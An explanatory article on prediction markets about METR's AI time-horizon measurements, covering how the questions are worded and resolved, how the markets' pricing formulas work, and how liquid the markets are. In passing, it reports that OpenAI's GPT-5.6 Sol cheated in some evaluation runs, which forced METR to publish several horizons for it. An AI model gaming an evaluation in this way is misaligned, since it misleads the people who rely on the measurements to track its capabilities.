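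Bayesian's Manifold market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* uses thresholds, and its rules allow early resolution once METR reports a long enough horizon. This frees traders' mana sooner, but it risks resolving an answer on a figure that METR later corrects. On 20 February, METR reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, above both the 12-hour and 14-hour thresholds. Eleven days later, it corrected the figure to one minute short of 12 hours. If Bayesian had resolved those two answers to YES in between, traders would have received mana based on a figure that METR then withdrew.

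The threshold rules are much shorter than You's. They cover "any AI system" that METR measures by the end of 2026. They have no separate release deadline and no provision for a new task suite or for cancellation.

The third design, the fitted doubling time, measures how fast the record is moving. The market copies a question from AI Digest's forecasting survey, and under its rules on Manifold, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has the final say. The doubling time comes from the slope of a line through the logarithms of 12 months' record-setting horizons. Ordinary least squares fits the line by minimizing the total squared error.

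The window covers the 12 months up to the most recent record, which may not match calendar year 2026. A trader called bh calculated that if METR never published another horizon after Opus 4.6, the line would run through seven models released between February 2025 and February 2026. The "2026" doubling time would then be 3.7 months, based almost entirely on 2025 models. The question would still have an answer, whereas a range market might have to resolve N/A.

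Bayesian preferred a fitted line over a single final figure because the last measurement of the year might be a fluke. Fitting a line only partly solves this problem, because the points at either end influence the line's slope the most. Suppose the true doubling time is 4 months and the last horizon of the year comes out twice as long as it should. Comparing only the first and last records would give a doubling time of 3 months, a line through four evenly spaced records would give 3.1, and a line through seven would give 3.3.

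The fit helps much more with an error that affects every model equally, because such an error moves the line up without making it steeper. This is why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time so robust.

A new task suite is a harder problem, because it can change some horizons more than others. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. On METR's first suite, their horizons were 138 and 289 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 3.4 months. On Time Horizon 1.1, they were 214 and 320 minutes, which implies about 6.2 months. Under the survey question's rules, Lifland is to use an updated suite if it is a "clear successor" with tasks of comparable difficulty at the same length.

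In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues gave him a real case to judge. The much longer tasks that Newsroom America describes seem a natural extension of the old suite, but the open-ended tasks are less obviously comparable to anything in it.

The survey question is also stricter than METR about what an AI system may do. The system's computing can't cost more than a person would be paid to do the same task. It also can't make many attempts and have an automatic grader pick the best, since human engineers don't get that help. If a model has seen the tasks in training, its score can be adjusted or thrown out. So Lifland could, in principle, reject a horizon that METR has published and every other market has accepted. Traders don't necessarily study such conditions before they bet. jim, who had offered to put Ṁ1,000 on a doubling time under 3 months, admitted he hadn't yet looked into exactly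 how the answer would be determined.

The table compares what happens in each market when something changes.

| Market | Models that count | Deadline for METR's figure | If METR changes its tasks | If the measurement fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best horizon, February 2026 | Released by 28 February | 30 April | Most comprehensive set counts | Creator might cancel |
| Best horizon, August 2026 | Released by 31 August | 31 October, by implication | "Headline" result counts | Market may resolve N/A |
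| Best horizon in 2026 (thresholds) | Any AI system | End of 2026 | No rule | No rule |
| Doubling time in 2026 | Record-setters in a 12-month window | End of 2026, or later if the judge agrees | Clear successor counts | Judge decides |

### The August 2026 market

You's August market pays on the highest METR horizon for any model released by 31 August 2026, and it closed on 31 October. Two copies on Manifold, from September 2025 and February 2026, had the same rules. The rules use METR's "headline" result because You expected METR to add longer tasks at some point. But the tasks in METR's old suite became too short to measure newer models before the new suite was ready.

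By the end of October, METR had published two leading results. It reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how one scores the runs in which the model cheated. METR published its update with longer tasks on 20 November, 20 days after the market closed.

The first difficulty is whether Mythos Preview had been "released", since Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to it and the August rules don't define the word. Samuel Albanie's question on whether the record would double in under 7 months, also on Manifold, used the date on which a model becomes "publicly accessible", which would exclude Mythos Preview. But METR's tracker is for "public" models, and METR says it publishes a horizon once a model is public. It published one for Mythos Preview, so it apparently considered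 limited access public enough or made an exception. The label "(early)" also raises doubt, because METR tested a version that may have differed from the one customers received.

Counting it seems more reasonable, because the market is meant to show how far AI has got and outside organisations were already using the model. But a trader who took "released" to mean that anyone could sign up would have a fair complaint.

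If Mythos Preview counts, its result of "at least 16 hours" must still be assigned to one of two ranges in the August market, "16 to 24 hours" or "24 hours or more". The boundary rule puts a value of 16 hours in the first range, but if 16 hours is a lower bound, either range is possible. METR's interval doesn't help to choose between them, because Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives it as 8.5 to 55 hours, which overlaps four of the market's six ranges. METR called the result "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks".

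If Mythos Preview doesn't count, the market may depend on Sol. The word "highest" supports using the largest of Sol's three figures, but the rules also require METR's headline result, and there may not be one among the three. METR normally re-scores runs that involved cheating, which is a reason to prefer the figure that gives no credit for it. An August copy of METR's tracker has no entry for Sol in its update log. If METR kept Sol off its main chart, it's hard to call any of the three figures a headline result.

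The N/A clause, which would cancel the question, doesn't quite fit. It applies if both METR no longer publishes a headline result and its new evaluations are too different to compare with those of mid-2025. On 31 October, METR still had its chart, with a warning attached. The clause was meant for a measurement that disappeared or changed, but METR's measurement had instead stopped being able to tell long horizons apart. The METR staff in Nikola's poll had put the chance of some such ambiguity by the end of the year at about 40%.

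The August rules also leave it unclear whether the November results could count. You's February rules use the figure METR has reported "as of April 30", but the August rules say only that the market is "closing after a two-month buffer period". The buffer is most naturally read as METR's deadline, as it was in February. Strictly, though, a closing date is when trading stops, so if You hadn't yet resolved the market by 20 November, a trader could have asked him to use any new measurement of a model from before September.

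The latest available copy of the market dates from February 2026, so it is unknown how You resolved it or how traders reacted. Based on the wording alone, "16 to 24 hours" is the best answer. Sixteen is the only number in METR's headline result for Mythos Preview, the boundary rule puts it in that range, and METR had published nothing that showed a horizon of 24 hours. Resolving the market N/A or splitting the payout between the top two ranges would also be defensible. An extra sentence in the rules, such as one stating that a lower bound counts as a value, would have prevented the problem.

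A threshold market is easier to resolve with the same result. In Bayesian's market, "at least 16 hours" resolves every answer up to "over 14 hours" to YES. It doesn't settle "over 16 hours", because the horizon could be exactly 16 hours, but that answer and the higher ones can stay open. Bayesian's market also runs to the end of December, so METR's November results arrived in time for it.

### When the wording is loose

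A less carefully worded question can lead to opposite answers even when everyone accepts METR's numbers. In 2025, the Manifold user plex asked whether the horizon's doubling time would exceed 6 months "for at least a 4 month period before 2026". Two traders interpreted this quite differently.

Usaar33 treated a 6-month doubling time as a growth rate of about 12% a month and asked whether progress had been slower than that over any four months. Between OpenAI's o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, he found growth of about 0.35% a day, a doubling time of 6.5 months, and bought YES. Mactuary instead asked whether each new model had doubled the record from six months earlier. GPT-5 had more than doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, so on his reading the four-month count restarted in August.

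plex clarified the rule on 30 November, a month before the market closed. It would resolve YES if, for four months in a row, no new model doubled the record from six months before. "I apologize for not specifying the math more precisely when writing this question", plex wrote. Even this wasn't enough for Usaar33, who wanted to know which record to compare with in a month when no new model came out.

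Opus 4.5 probably made the details irrelevant. It came out less than four months after GPT-5, and its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was more than twice GPT-5's, so it doubled any record that plex could have chosen. Under plex's rule, the market should have resolved NO. Usaar33's reading would still have given YES, because a later model's result doesn't change the slow growth between April and August.

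Jacob Pfau wrote the Manifold market *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* in mid-2024, before METR's time-horizon measurement existed. He asked whether AI would take less than a year to go from over 50% success on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes to over 50% on tasks of 1 to 4 hours. METR then began to report a single time horizon for each model, which doesn't directly give the success rate for either group of tasks.

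In September 2025, Pfau proposed replacing the two groups with their geometric means, 30 minutes and 2 hours. This follows from METR's curve, which is symmetrical around the 50% point when task length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If tasks are spread evenly on that scale between 15 and 60 minutes, a model with a 30-minute horizon will succeed at exactly half of them on average, because its better results on the shorter tasks offset its worse results on the longer ones.

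Pfau measured the interval from an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 in August 2025, which was about ten months. Sonnet's time horizon was 29 minutes, one minute less than his own rule required. But a later starting model would only have shortened the interval, so this error couldn't have changed the answer. He asked anyone who objected to suggest a better method, and resolved the market YES the next day.

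His choice of 30 minutes and 2 hours also turned out not to matter much. If he had used the upper ends, 60 minutes and 4 hours, the second milestone would still have followed the first well within a year, since o3 passed 60 minutes in April 2025 and Opus 4.5 passed 4 hours that November.

Albanie, by contrast, changed his rules while there was plenty of time left. He had planned to measure the doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes. A trader objected that the model was well above the trend, so Albanie started from the trend line's 40 minutes and set the target at 80. Another trader disliked the change because a model could now "double" the record by beating Claude by about a third. Both versions are reasonable, but the second was much easier to satisfy. With a horizon of around 100 minutes, o3 cleared the new target within two months of the starting date, but no model doubled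 Claude's own figure until GPT-5.

### Who decides

The creator of a Manifold market normally resolves it, so You and plex could easily clarify what they had meant. But creators may hold positions in their own markets. To address this, Pfau promised not to bet on his question, and Lifland is the named judge for the doubling-time market.

Polymarket has long settled most of its contracts through UMA, a separate blockchain system for resolving questions. A proposer puts up a bond and states the outcome. If nobody challenges it within a fixed period, usually about two hours, the contract pays out. A challenger must also put up a bond, and if the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote on it, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens held. Voters can have money on the contract they are judging, so there can still be a conflict of interest.

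Kalshi works more like a traditional exchange. It writes the terms of each contract, names the source that will determine the outcome, and files the terms with the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Kalshi then decides the outcome itself. It has more to lose from a bad decision than a Manifold creator does, and less freedom to explain later what a question was supposed to mean.

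A contract can be vague even when the procedure for resolving it is formal. In Struct's record of the Polymarket bundle for 2025, one item is a score of 90% on FrontierMath, with no tier or version of the problem set specified. This didn't matter in 2025, when no model came near 90%, but it would have by June 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 87% on tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on the second version of tier 4. The next model could easily reach 90% on one set and miss it on the other, and UMA's voters would have to decide which set the contract meant. Manifold's long list of AI questions avoids this problem by giving tiers 1 to 3 and tier 4 separate entries.

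A contract would also need to specify who runs the test. The scores for Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI, which used its standard scaffold and the maximum reasoning effort. A company's own test of the same model might give a score a few points higher or lower.

It is unclear how Polymarket settled the 2025 bundle, but FrontierMath was probably not the difficult part. The contract, which paid Yes only if nothing on its list happened, also covered the Mathematical Olympiad and *Time*'s Person of the Year. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores at the gold-medal level, though the Olympiad gives medals only to human contestants. In December, *Time* chose "the architects of AI", who are people. Whether either event happened therefore depends on how strictly the contract is read.

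## How trades set the price

Until a market resolves, its price changes only when somebody trades. On most exchanges, a trade needs a buyer and a seller at about the same time. A question about METR's time horizon may attract only about 60 traders in a year, so a buyer could wait days for a seller. Manifold avoids this delay with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade.

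### Manifold's formula

According to Manifold's *Maniswap*, the formula adapts one from the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, and a user called Pepe suggested it. A yes-or-no market has a pool of YES and NO shares. One YES share and one NO share always pay Ṁ1 between them, so Manifold can turn any Ṁ1 into one of each. If the pool holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, the simplest version of the formula keeps their product constant:

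*y* × *n* = *k*

The price of a YES share is then

*P* = *n* / (*y* + *n*).

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 shares of each kind, so *k* is 1,000,000 and the price is 50%. A trader bets Ṁ100 on YES. Manifold turns her mana into 100 YES and 100 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 1,100 of each. To bring the product back to 1,000,000, Manifold leaves 1,000,000 / 1,100 ≈ 909 YES shares in the pool and gives her the other 191. The new price is 1,100 / 2,009, or about 55%.

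If the price had stayed at 50%, she would have received 200 shares. But each share costs slightly more than the one before, so she pays an average of Ṁ0.52 per share. A second Ṁ100 bet would buy only 176 shares and raise the price to 59%. Splitting a bet gains nothing, because a single Ṁ200 bet buys the same 367 shares as the two bets combined.

*Designing prediction markets*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the requirement that each share in a tiny purchase should cost the current probability, *P*. This requirement keeps the product of the pool's YES and NO shares constant. If a trader spends a tiny amount *d* on YES, a pool with *n* NO shares gains *d* more, so its NO holdings rise by a fraction *d*/*n*. The pool also gains *d* YES shares but gives the trader *d*/*P* of them, so its YES holdings fall by the same fraction, and the product doesn't change. The essay notes that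 a different formula for the price would lead to a different rule.

The simple version wastes money when a market opens far from 50%. A sponsor with Ṁ100 can create 100 shares of each kind, but a pool that opens at 33% can hold only 50 of the NO shares. Manifold's yes-or-no markets solve this with a weight *p*:

*y*ᵖ × *n*¹⁻ᵖ = *k*, with *P* = *pn* / (*pn* + (1 − *p*)*y*).

With *p* at one third, the sponsor can put all her mana into a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares that opens at 33%. A Ṁ10 bet on YES then moves the price to 40%, compared with 42% in the smaller pool.

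Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* says that yes-or-no markets switched to this design in March 2022. Before that, they used a version of pari-mutuel betting, in which winners divide a common pot, so a trader's payout could shrink as others bet on the same answer. A trader's payout now depends only on how many shares she holds.

### Keeping the ranges at 100%

A range market has a separate pool for each answer. Manifold links these pools because otherwise a bet on one range would raise its price without lowering the others, and the total would exceed 100%. A market's creator can instead choose independent answers, which a threshold market needs.

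The link works because a NO share in one range is worth the same as one YES share in every other range combined. At the January prices in Josh You's February 2026 market, NO on "6 to 8 hours" cost exactly as much as the other five YES shares combined.

In a 2025 post on Manifold, the user Eliza gives the pools of a three-answer market with a Ṁ1,000 subsidy. Each answer uses the plain product formula, and her figures imply that each pool opened with 500 YES and 250 NO shares, for a price of 33%. If the pools were unlinked, a Ṁ100 bet on answer A would raise its price to 49.5%, and the three prices would add up to 116%.

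In the linked market, some of the Ṁ100 buys NO shares in B and C instead. Together, one NO share in B and one in C pay Ṁ2 if A wins and Ṁ1 if it doesn't, the same as Ṁ1 in cash plus a YES share in A. The trader can keep the A share and spend the Ṁ1 again. By the time the prices total 100%, A has risen to 44% and B and C have each fallen to 28%. The trader gets about 259 shares in A, 16 more than from the unlinked pool.

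*Designing prediction markets* describes an initial plan to use one pool for all the answers, which ran into problems, and concludes that Manifold's linked pools are better in every respect.

### Hanson's scoring rule

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the classic automated market maker, which is about two decades older than Manifold's. It builds on scoring rules, which reward a forecaster according to the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave that outcome probability *r* receives *b* × ln *r* plus a constant, and her best strategy is to report what she believes. But a scoring rule does not combine different people's forecasts into one.

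Hanson's solution was to have everyone share one forecast. Anyone can change it at any time, and receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Suppose a trader raises "8 to 16 hours" from 13% to 30% and scales the other ranges down in proportion. If the outcome falls in that range, she gains *b* × ln(0.30 / 0.13), or 0.84*b*. If it doesn't, she loses 0.22*b*. If the true chance is 30%, she gains about 0.1*b* on average.

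This is equivalent to a market in shares. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the formula in a form that is easy to program. If traders hold *q*₁ shares in the first answer, *q*₂ in the second and so on up to answer *N*, the total they have paid depends on a cost function:

*C* = *b* × ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*) + … + exp(*q*_N/*b*))

A trader pays the difference between *C* after her trade and *C* before it. The price of answer *i* is

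*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / (exp(*q*₁/*b*) + … + exp(*q*_N/*b*)).

The denominator contains every answer, so the prices always add up to 1 without linking separate pools. If six ranges start at 16.7% each and *b* is Ṁ500, a trader pays Ṁ126 for 500 shares in one range. Its price rises to 35%, and the other five fall to 13% each. The other ranges keep their odds relative to one another, so a bet on "8 to 16 hours" doesn't change how likely "4 to 6" is compared with "6 to 8".

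The sponsor funds the winnings, but each trader in effect pays off the one before her, so the sponsor owes only for the overall change from the first forecast to the last. If the market opens with *N* equal prices and closes with 100% on the right answer, the sponsor owes *b* × ln(1 / (1/*N*)), or *b* ln *N*. For six ranges that is 1.79*b*, or Ṁ896 in the example, however many people trade.

A sponsor who already knows something can expect to lose less by opening the market at her own best estimates. If she opened at the January prices in You's market and those were the true probabilities, her worst expected loss would be about 1.11*b* by Hanson's formula. She could lose more if her estimates were badly wrong. "Under 2 hours" was at 0.4%, and she could have lost 5.5*b* if it had won.

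### What the sponsor gets for the money

The sponsor is paying for information. Without a subsidy, one trader's winnings are another's losses, so a sensible trader should ask why anyone wants to bet against her. In Hanson's extreme example, one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. The others won't trade with her, so the price in an ordinary market never reflects what she knows. A subsidised market maker will always trade, so even a single informed person can move the price and expect a profit. Chen and Pennock point out that a market maker that loses money on average gives the traders as a group something to win.

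Manifold's sponsors are in much the same position. The fee for creating a market goes into its pool, anyone can add more, and the site warns sponsors to expect a loss. In the pool with 1,000 shares of each kind, traders who push the price to 90% leave 333 YES shares in it. If YES then wins, the sponsor gets back Ṁ333 of her Ṁ1,000, and the traders get the other Ṁ667.

### Order books and limit orders

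Polymarket and Kalshi both use order books, as Prediction Markets World's *Order books vs AMMs in prediction markets* notes. An order book is a list of traders' limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell at a stated price or better. A trader can take the best offer on the list to trade immediately, or add a new offer and wait.

An order to buy YES can be matched with an order to buy NO, even if no one who owns a YES share is selling. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, describe how Polymarket matches a bid of $0.60 for YES with a bid of $0.40 for NO. The two bids add up to a dollar, which Polymarket converts into a YES share for one buyer and a NO share for the other. The process runs in reverse when a YES holder and a NO holder want to sell at prices that add up to a dollar.

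An order book needs no subsidy and can absorb very large bets if enough people post offers. When few do, the spread (the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell) widens, as in the Polymarket contract on Anthropic's valuation. If nobody posts an offer on one side, someone who wants to trade against that side has no price. This may be why a play-money site that lets anyone ask anything uses a formula to set prices, while exchanges that choose questions for their popularity don't need one.

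Manifold uses both. Its users can post limit orders, and Manifold fills trades against them before turning to the formula. In the earlier example, the pool held 1,000 shares of each kind. Suppose someone also has a standing order to buy NO at 52%, paying Ṁ0.48 per share, and a trader bets Ṁ100 on YES. The first Ṁ41 goes to the pool and moves the price from 50% to 52%. The remaining Ṁ59 buys shares at Ṁ0.52 each from the standing order, as long as at least about Ṁ55 of that order is unfilled. The trader gets 194 shares instead of 191, and the price stops at 52% instead of 55%.

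A user can also post orders on both sides and act as a small market maker. In an example from Manifold's FAQ, a trader who thinks the right price is between 25% and 30% offers Ṁ100 for YES at 25% and Ṁ280 for NO at 30%. Each order would buy 400 shares. If both fill, the trader has spent Ṁ380 and is guaranteed Ṁ400 back.

Limit orders are more complicated in a range market. A large bet on "8 to 16 hours" lowers the other five prices, which can trigger someone's order to buy "16 hours or more", and that purchase moves the other prices again. Heidari, Lahaie and Pennock show in *Integrating Market Makers, Limit Orders, and Continuous Trade* that when orders interact this way, there may be no sequence of trades that reaches an efficient result and meets their conditions for fairness to traders.

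### How one order can hold a price

The February market had some very large limit orders. One trader offered to spend Ṁ10,000 on YES at 30% for "16 hours or more", enough for 33,333 shares. To push the price below 30%, other traders would have had to buy 33,333 NO shares from that order at Ṁ0.70 each, for a total of Ṁ23,333. Total trading in the market was only Ṁ49,000 by January. While such an order stands, a price of 30% mostly reflects one trader's opinion and other traders' unwillingness to spend Ṁ23,333 to move the price.

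Another order was for Ṁ25,000 of NO at 29%, which would hold the price down. NO shares cost Ṁ0.71 each at 29%, so the order was enough for about 35,200 of them. Traders who thought the chance was higher would have had to spend about Ṁ10,200 on YES to push the price above 29%.

The trader's comment didn't name the range. The two orders can't both have been open on the same range at the same time, because a bid of Ṁ0.30 for YES and a bid of Ṁ0.71 for NO add up to more than Ṁ1. Manifold would have matched them immediately, and the NO order was large enough to fill the YES order completely.

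By January, "16 hours or more" had dropped to 4% on Manifold, so the YES order was gone. Either its owner had withdrawn it or others had filled it. If others had filled it, he had paid Ṁ10,000 for shares then worth about Ṁ1,300. Before the drop, the price may have stayed at 30% for some time without broad agreement that 30% was right. Someone who wanted to mislead people could place the same kind of order, but an honest trader with strong opinions would have the same effect on the price.

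Smaller orders can look more like haggling. In early February, jim offered on Manifold to buy Ṁ500 of YES at 5%, apparently for the same top range, and invited Bayesian to take the other side. Bayesian thought 5% was too low. jim raised the offer to 7% and then 10%, and Bayesian posted an order for Ṁ3,000 of NO at 15%. Neither was willing to trade between 10% and 15%, so in that range the price depended on the formula and on other traders.

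Standing orders are risky when news can arrive at any time. Manifold's *Making limit orders safe from breaking news* (2025) warns that whoever reads the news first can fill an order that its owner placed on old information. If a trader had left an order open to buy "6 to 8 hours" at 50% on the day METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6, she would have received nearly worthless shares within minutes. One proposed remedy is to cap how much of an order others can fill per hour.

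Manifold's *The Yunaplan for Liquidity* proposes turning ordinary bets into limit orders that last between one and five seconds. A Ṁ10,000 bet on YES might otherwise push the formula's price from 50% to 90%. Under the plan, the price would stop at 55%, and bots would have a few seconds to decide whether to fill the rest of the order.

### Trading between related markets

The formula sets each market's price separately, so if two markets on the same event have different prices, someone has to notice and trade to close the gap. Users on Manifold give the example of one market at 40% and another at 50%. A trader who buys 100 YES shares in the first and 100 NO shares in the second spends about Ṁ90 and receives Ṁ100 whatever happens. Profiting from inconsistent prices in this way is called arbitrage, and it pushes the two prices together. Manifold leaves arbitrage to users and their bots, and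 one programmer considered the bounty offered there for an automatic tool far too small.

Such gaps also persist in real-money markets. Saguillo and colleagues examined Polymarket questions that resolved in the year to April 2025 and estimated that traders had made about $40 million from arbitrage, within single markets and between related ones. A trader has to buy the two halves of an arbitrage separately, and one order may fill while the other doesn't.

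Prices in the METR markets should also constrain one another. If the record in the August 2026 range market is more than 16 hours, "over 16 hours" should also pay in the end-of-year threshold market, so the August market should never give that outcome a higher chance than the threshold market does. Traders in the threshold market put "over 16 hours" at 71%. If traders in the August market had put 80% on the two ranges from 16 hours up, the four lower ranges would have cost Ṁ0.20 together, and a trader could have bought all four plus "over 16 hours" for Ṁ0.91. One of the lower ranges would have paid Ṁ1 if the August record fell short of 16 hours, and "over 16 hours" would have paid Ṁ1 if the record went higher. The actual August prices left at most 32% for 16 hours or more, so there was no such opportunity.

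The guarantee could also fail, because METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview could count as "16 to 24 hours" in August without counting as "over 16 hours". Every share in the package could then lose. An N/A resolution would also remove the guarantee, by cancelling half of the trade and leaving an ordinary bet.

Doubling times are even harder to connect. In Manifold's doubling-time market, a trader announced an "arbitrage opportunity" and linked to the threshold market. The trader first calculated that a 3-month doubling time would require a horizon of 43 hours by late November 2026, then corrected this to 85. The same arithmetic, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, gives the horizons below.

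| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Traders' chance of a faster doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 85 hours | 18% |
| 3.5 months | 57 hours | 36% |
| 4 months | 43 hours | 53% |
| 4.5 months | 34 hours | 70% |

Traders thus gave a 70% chance to a pace that would bring the record to at least 34 hours, while those in the threshold market gave only a 23% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. The prices may date from different weeks, but that alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

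Much of it probably comes from the fitted line, which can cover a large part of 2025. A trader who bet against a doubling time under 4.5 months and on a horizon over 32 hours would have paid about Ṁ0.53 for the pair. She would have lost both bets in bh's scenario, where no model ever beats Opus 4.6, so the pair wasn't arbitrage, though it might still have been a very good bet.

Someone who does find a safe profit may have to wait months for it. Manifold makes the wait easier by lending traders mana against their open positions, with free loans available daily. It limits the loans on any one market to 5% of a trader's equity, so a large arbitrage position still ties up most of the mana invested in it.

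## Liquidity, how much there is and what it does to accuracy

How much weight a price deserves depends partly on liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price far. On Manifold, a Ṁ100 bet moves a pool with 1,000 shares of each kind from 50% to 55%, but it moves a pool a tenth of that size from 50% to 80%. A price of 80% in the smaller market may therefore reflect one person's opinion. Liquidity is easy to misjudge because the most prominent number on a market's page is often the total amount traded, which is a different quantity.

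### Depth, spread and volume

Depth is the amount of money it takes to move the price by a given number of points. In Manifold's simplest pool, where *k* is the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares, raising the price from *P*₀ to *P*₁ costs

√*k* × (√(*P*₁ / (1 − *P*₁)) − √(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀))).

For the larger pool, √*k* is 1,000. Moving the price from 50% to 60% costs Ṁ225. Moving it from 90% to 95% costs Ṁ1,359, but moving it from 90% down to 85% costs Ṁ87. So a single doubter can lower a near-certain price cheaply, while someone who thinks it should be closer to 100% has to pay much more to raise it.

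In an order book, depth comes from the offers traders have posted. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows the book for a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025, six days before the figure came out. The last trade was at 28 cents, so Kalshi displayed a 28% chance. The cheapest Yes contracts on offer cost 32 cents, but only $33.60 worth were available. Another $3,336 worth cost 33 cents. A trader who spent $50 would have raised the displayed chance from 28% to 33%, and the next $3,300 wouldn't have raised it further.

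The spread in that market was 4 cents, with the best offer to buy at 28 cents and the best offer to sell at 32. The spread measures the cost of a very small trade, but not how much can be traded at either price. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, examined the order books of 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026. At the median, the best price level held only 14% of the depth on the ten best levels. The median spread was about 2 cents for contracts priced near 50 cents. For contracts under 10 cents, it was 18% of the price, or roughly 0.9 cents on a 5-cent contract. Someone who bought that contract and immediately sold it would lose about a sixth of her money.

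Volume only grows, while open interest falls when people close their positions. Suppose one trader buys 100 Yes contracts at 60 cents and another buys the matching 100 No contracts at 40 cents. Volume and open interest are both 100 contracts. If the Yes buyer sells to a newcomer the next day, volume rises to 200 and open interest stays at 100. If the newcomer and the No holder then cash out together, volume reaches 300 and open interest falls to zero.

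Volume figures can also be too high. Polymarket's raw records list both sides of each trade, so a simple sum counts the same money twice (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026, *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*). Some of the remaining volume may be wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of Polymarket's lifetime volume looks like wash trading. Dubach found a median wash-trading share of only 1% per market and a maximum of 22%, but he counted only trades that a wallet made with itself or that two wallets reversed within a few minutes, so his method misses schemes that involve more wallets.

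An exchange can have high total volume even when most of its markets are thinly traded. *LOPMM* (2026), a proposal for pricing parlays, reports 11.4 million parlay trades on Kalshi in one week, spread over 5.76 million different parlays, an average of about two trades each.

The number of traders is the least informative of these figures, because it includes everyone who ever placed a bet. The next trade depends on how many people have offers standing now and how large those offers are. In Dubach's median market, the standing offers that traders accepted were about as concentrated as if 32 equally active wallets had posted them. In the most concentrated tenth of markets, the equivalent number was 8 or fewer.

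### What the AI markets had

In its last available copy, Manifold's February 2026 market on the best time horizon had 91 traders, Ṁ89,000 of volume and about Ṁ2,000 of liquidity in its pools. The volume is more than 40 times the liquidity, so it greatly overstates the market's depth. If all Ṁ2,000 had been in the pools when the six ranges started at about 17% each, a Ṁ100 bet on one range would have raised it to about 28%, even with the pools linked.

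Traders' limit orders added to the depth the pools provided. Bayesian's order for Ṁ3,000 of NO on the top range was larger than all the pools together. How much depth an order adds depends on its price as well as its size. Filling a Ṁ500 order for YES on "16 hours or more" at 6% would have taken about Ṁ7,800 of NO, while filling a larger order, Ṁ600 for YES on "8 to 16 hours" at 60%, would have taken only Ṁ400 of NO.

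The 6% order was the newest comment in that copy, and "16 hours or more" stood at 7%. METR had by then published its result for Claude Opus 4.6, so some traders surely thought 7% was too high. But they could gain at most about Ṁ0.07 per share by betting against it, and a determined buyer was waiting at 6%.

The nearest real-money comparison is Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation. The table shows its eight answers in early November 2026. The selling price is one dollar minus the cost of a No share.

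| Valuation at IPO | Cost of Yes | Yes sells for | Spread | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | 2.4¢ | 0.6¢ | 1.8¢ | $12,323 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 7.8¢ | 5.1¢ | 2.7¢ | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 68.3¢ | 62.7¢ | 5.6¢ | $67,976 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 21.0¢ | 15.0¢ | 6.0¢ | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 11.1¢ | 3.2¢ | 7.9¢ | $52,326 |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.6¢ | 0.3¢ | 0.3¢ | $17,232 |
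| $2.50 trillion or more | 0.3¢ | 0.2¢ | 0.1¢ | $12,378 |
| No IPO by end of 2027 | 2.5¢ | 0.7¢ | 1.8¢ | $10,447 |

The three answers with the most volume also had the widest spreads. Volume accumulates from the day a market opens, and traders had earlier expected a valuation of around $2 trillion, so much of the trading in the middle ranges probably took place before the outlook changed. That earlier trading doesn't help someone who wants to trade today.

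A full set of Yes shares across all eight answers cost $1.14 to buy and could be sold for $0.88, although exactly one share in the set would pay a dollar. The rule that the prices in a range market must add up to 100% holds only within those limits. Polymarket's page showed three different chances for the leading range, 62.8%, 65.5% and 68%, all within the spread.

These spreads are wide for contracts that aren't especially small. The median amount staked on a contract in Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data was $8,982. The data run to April 2025 and exclude contracts with less than $1,000 of volume. Every answer in the Anthropic market had more volume than that median, though the two exchanges may count volume somewhat differently.

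### Why they stay thin

Thinly traded markets are common. Mancino and colleagues counted $28.4 billion of trading on Polymarket between January 2024 and March 2026, in about 623,000 markets. Their figures imply that the 1,000 largest markets, fewer than 0.2% of them, accounted for about a third of the money. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up 92% of total trading.

Those subjects attract casual traders, whom better-informed traders need as counterparties. Bürgi and colleagues found that people on Kalshi who accepted someone else's offer lost an average of 31% per contract after fees, mostly because they bought cheap long shots that hardly ever won. People who posted the offers lost about 10%, but made a small profit on contracts that cost 50 cents or more.

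*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) explains how bettors' losses keep a market liquid. Across 41.6 million Kalshi trades, traders bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly settled No. Market makers earned enough from these mistakes to cover their losses to better-informed traders. They can earn much less this way from a question about METR's 50% time horizon, because few people bet on it for fun, and those who do have probably read METR's last report. Market makers would also risk METR publishing its next result while their offers were still open.

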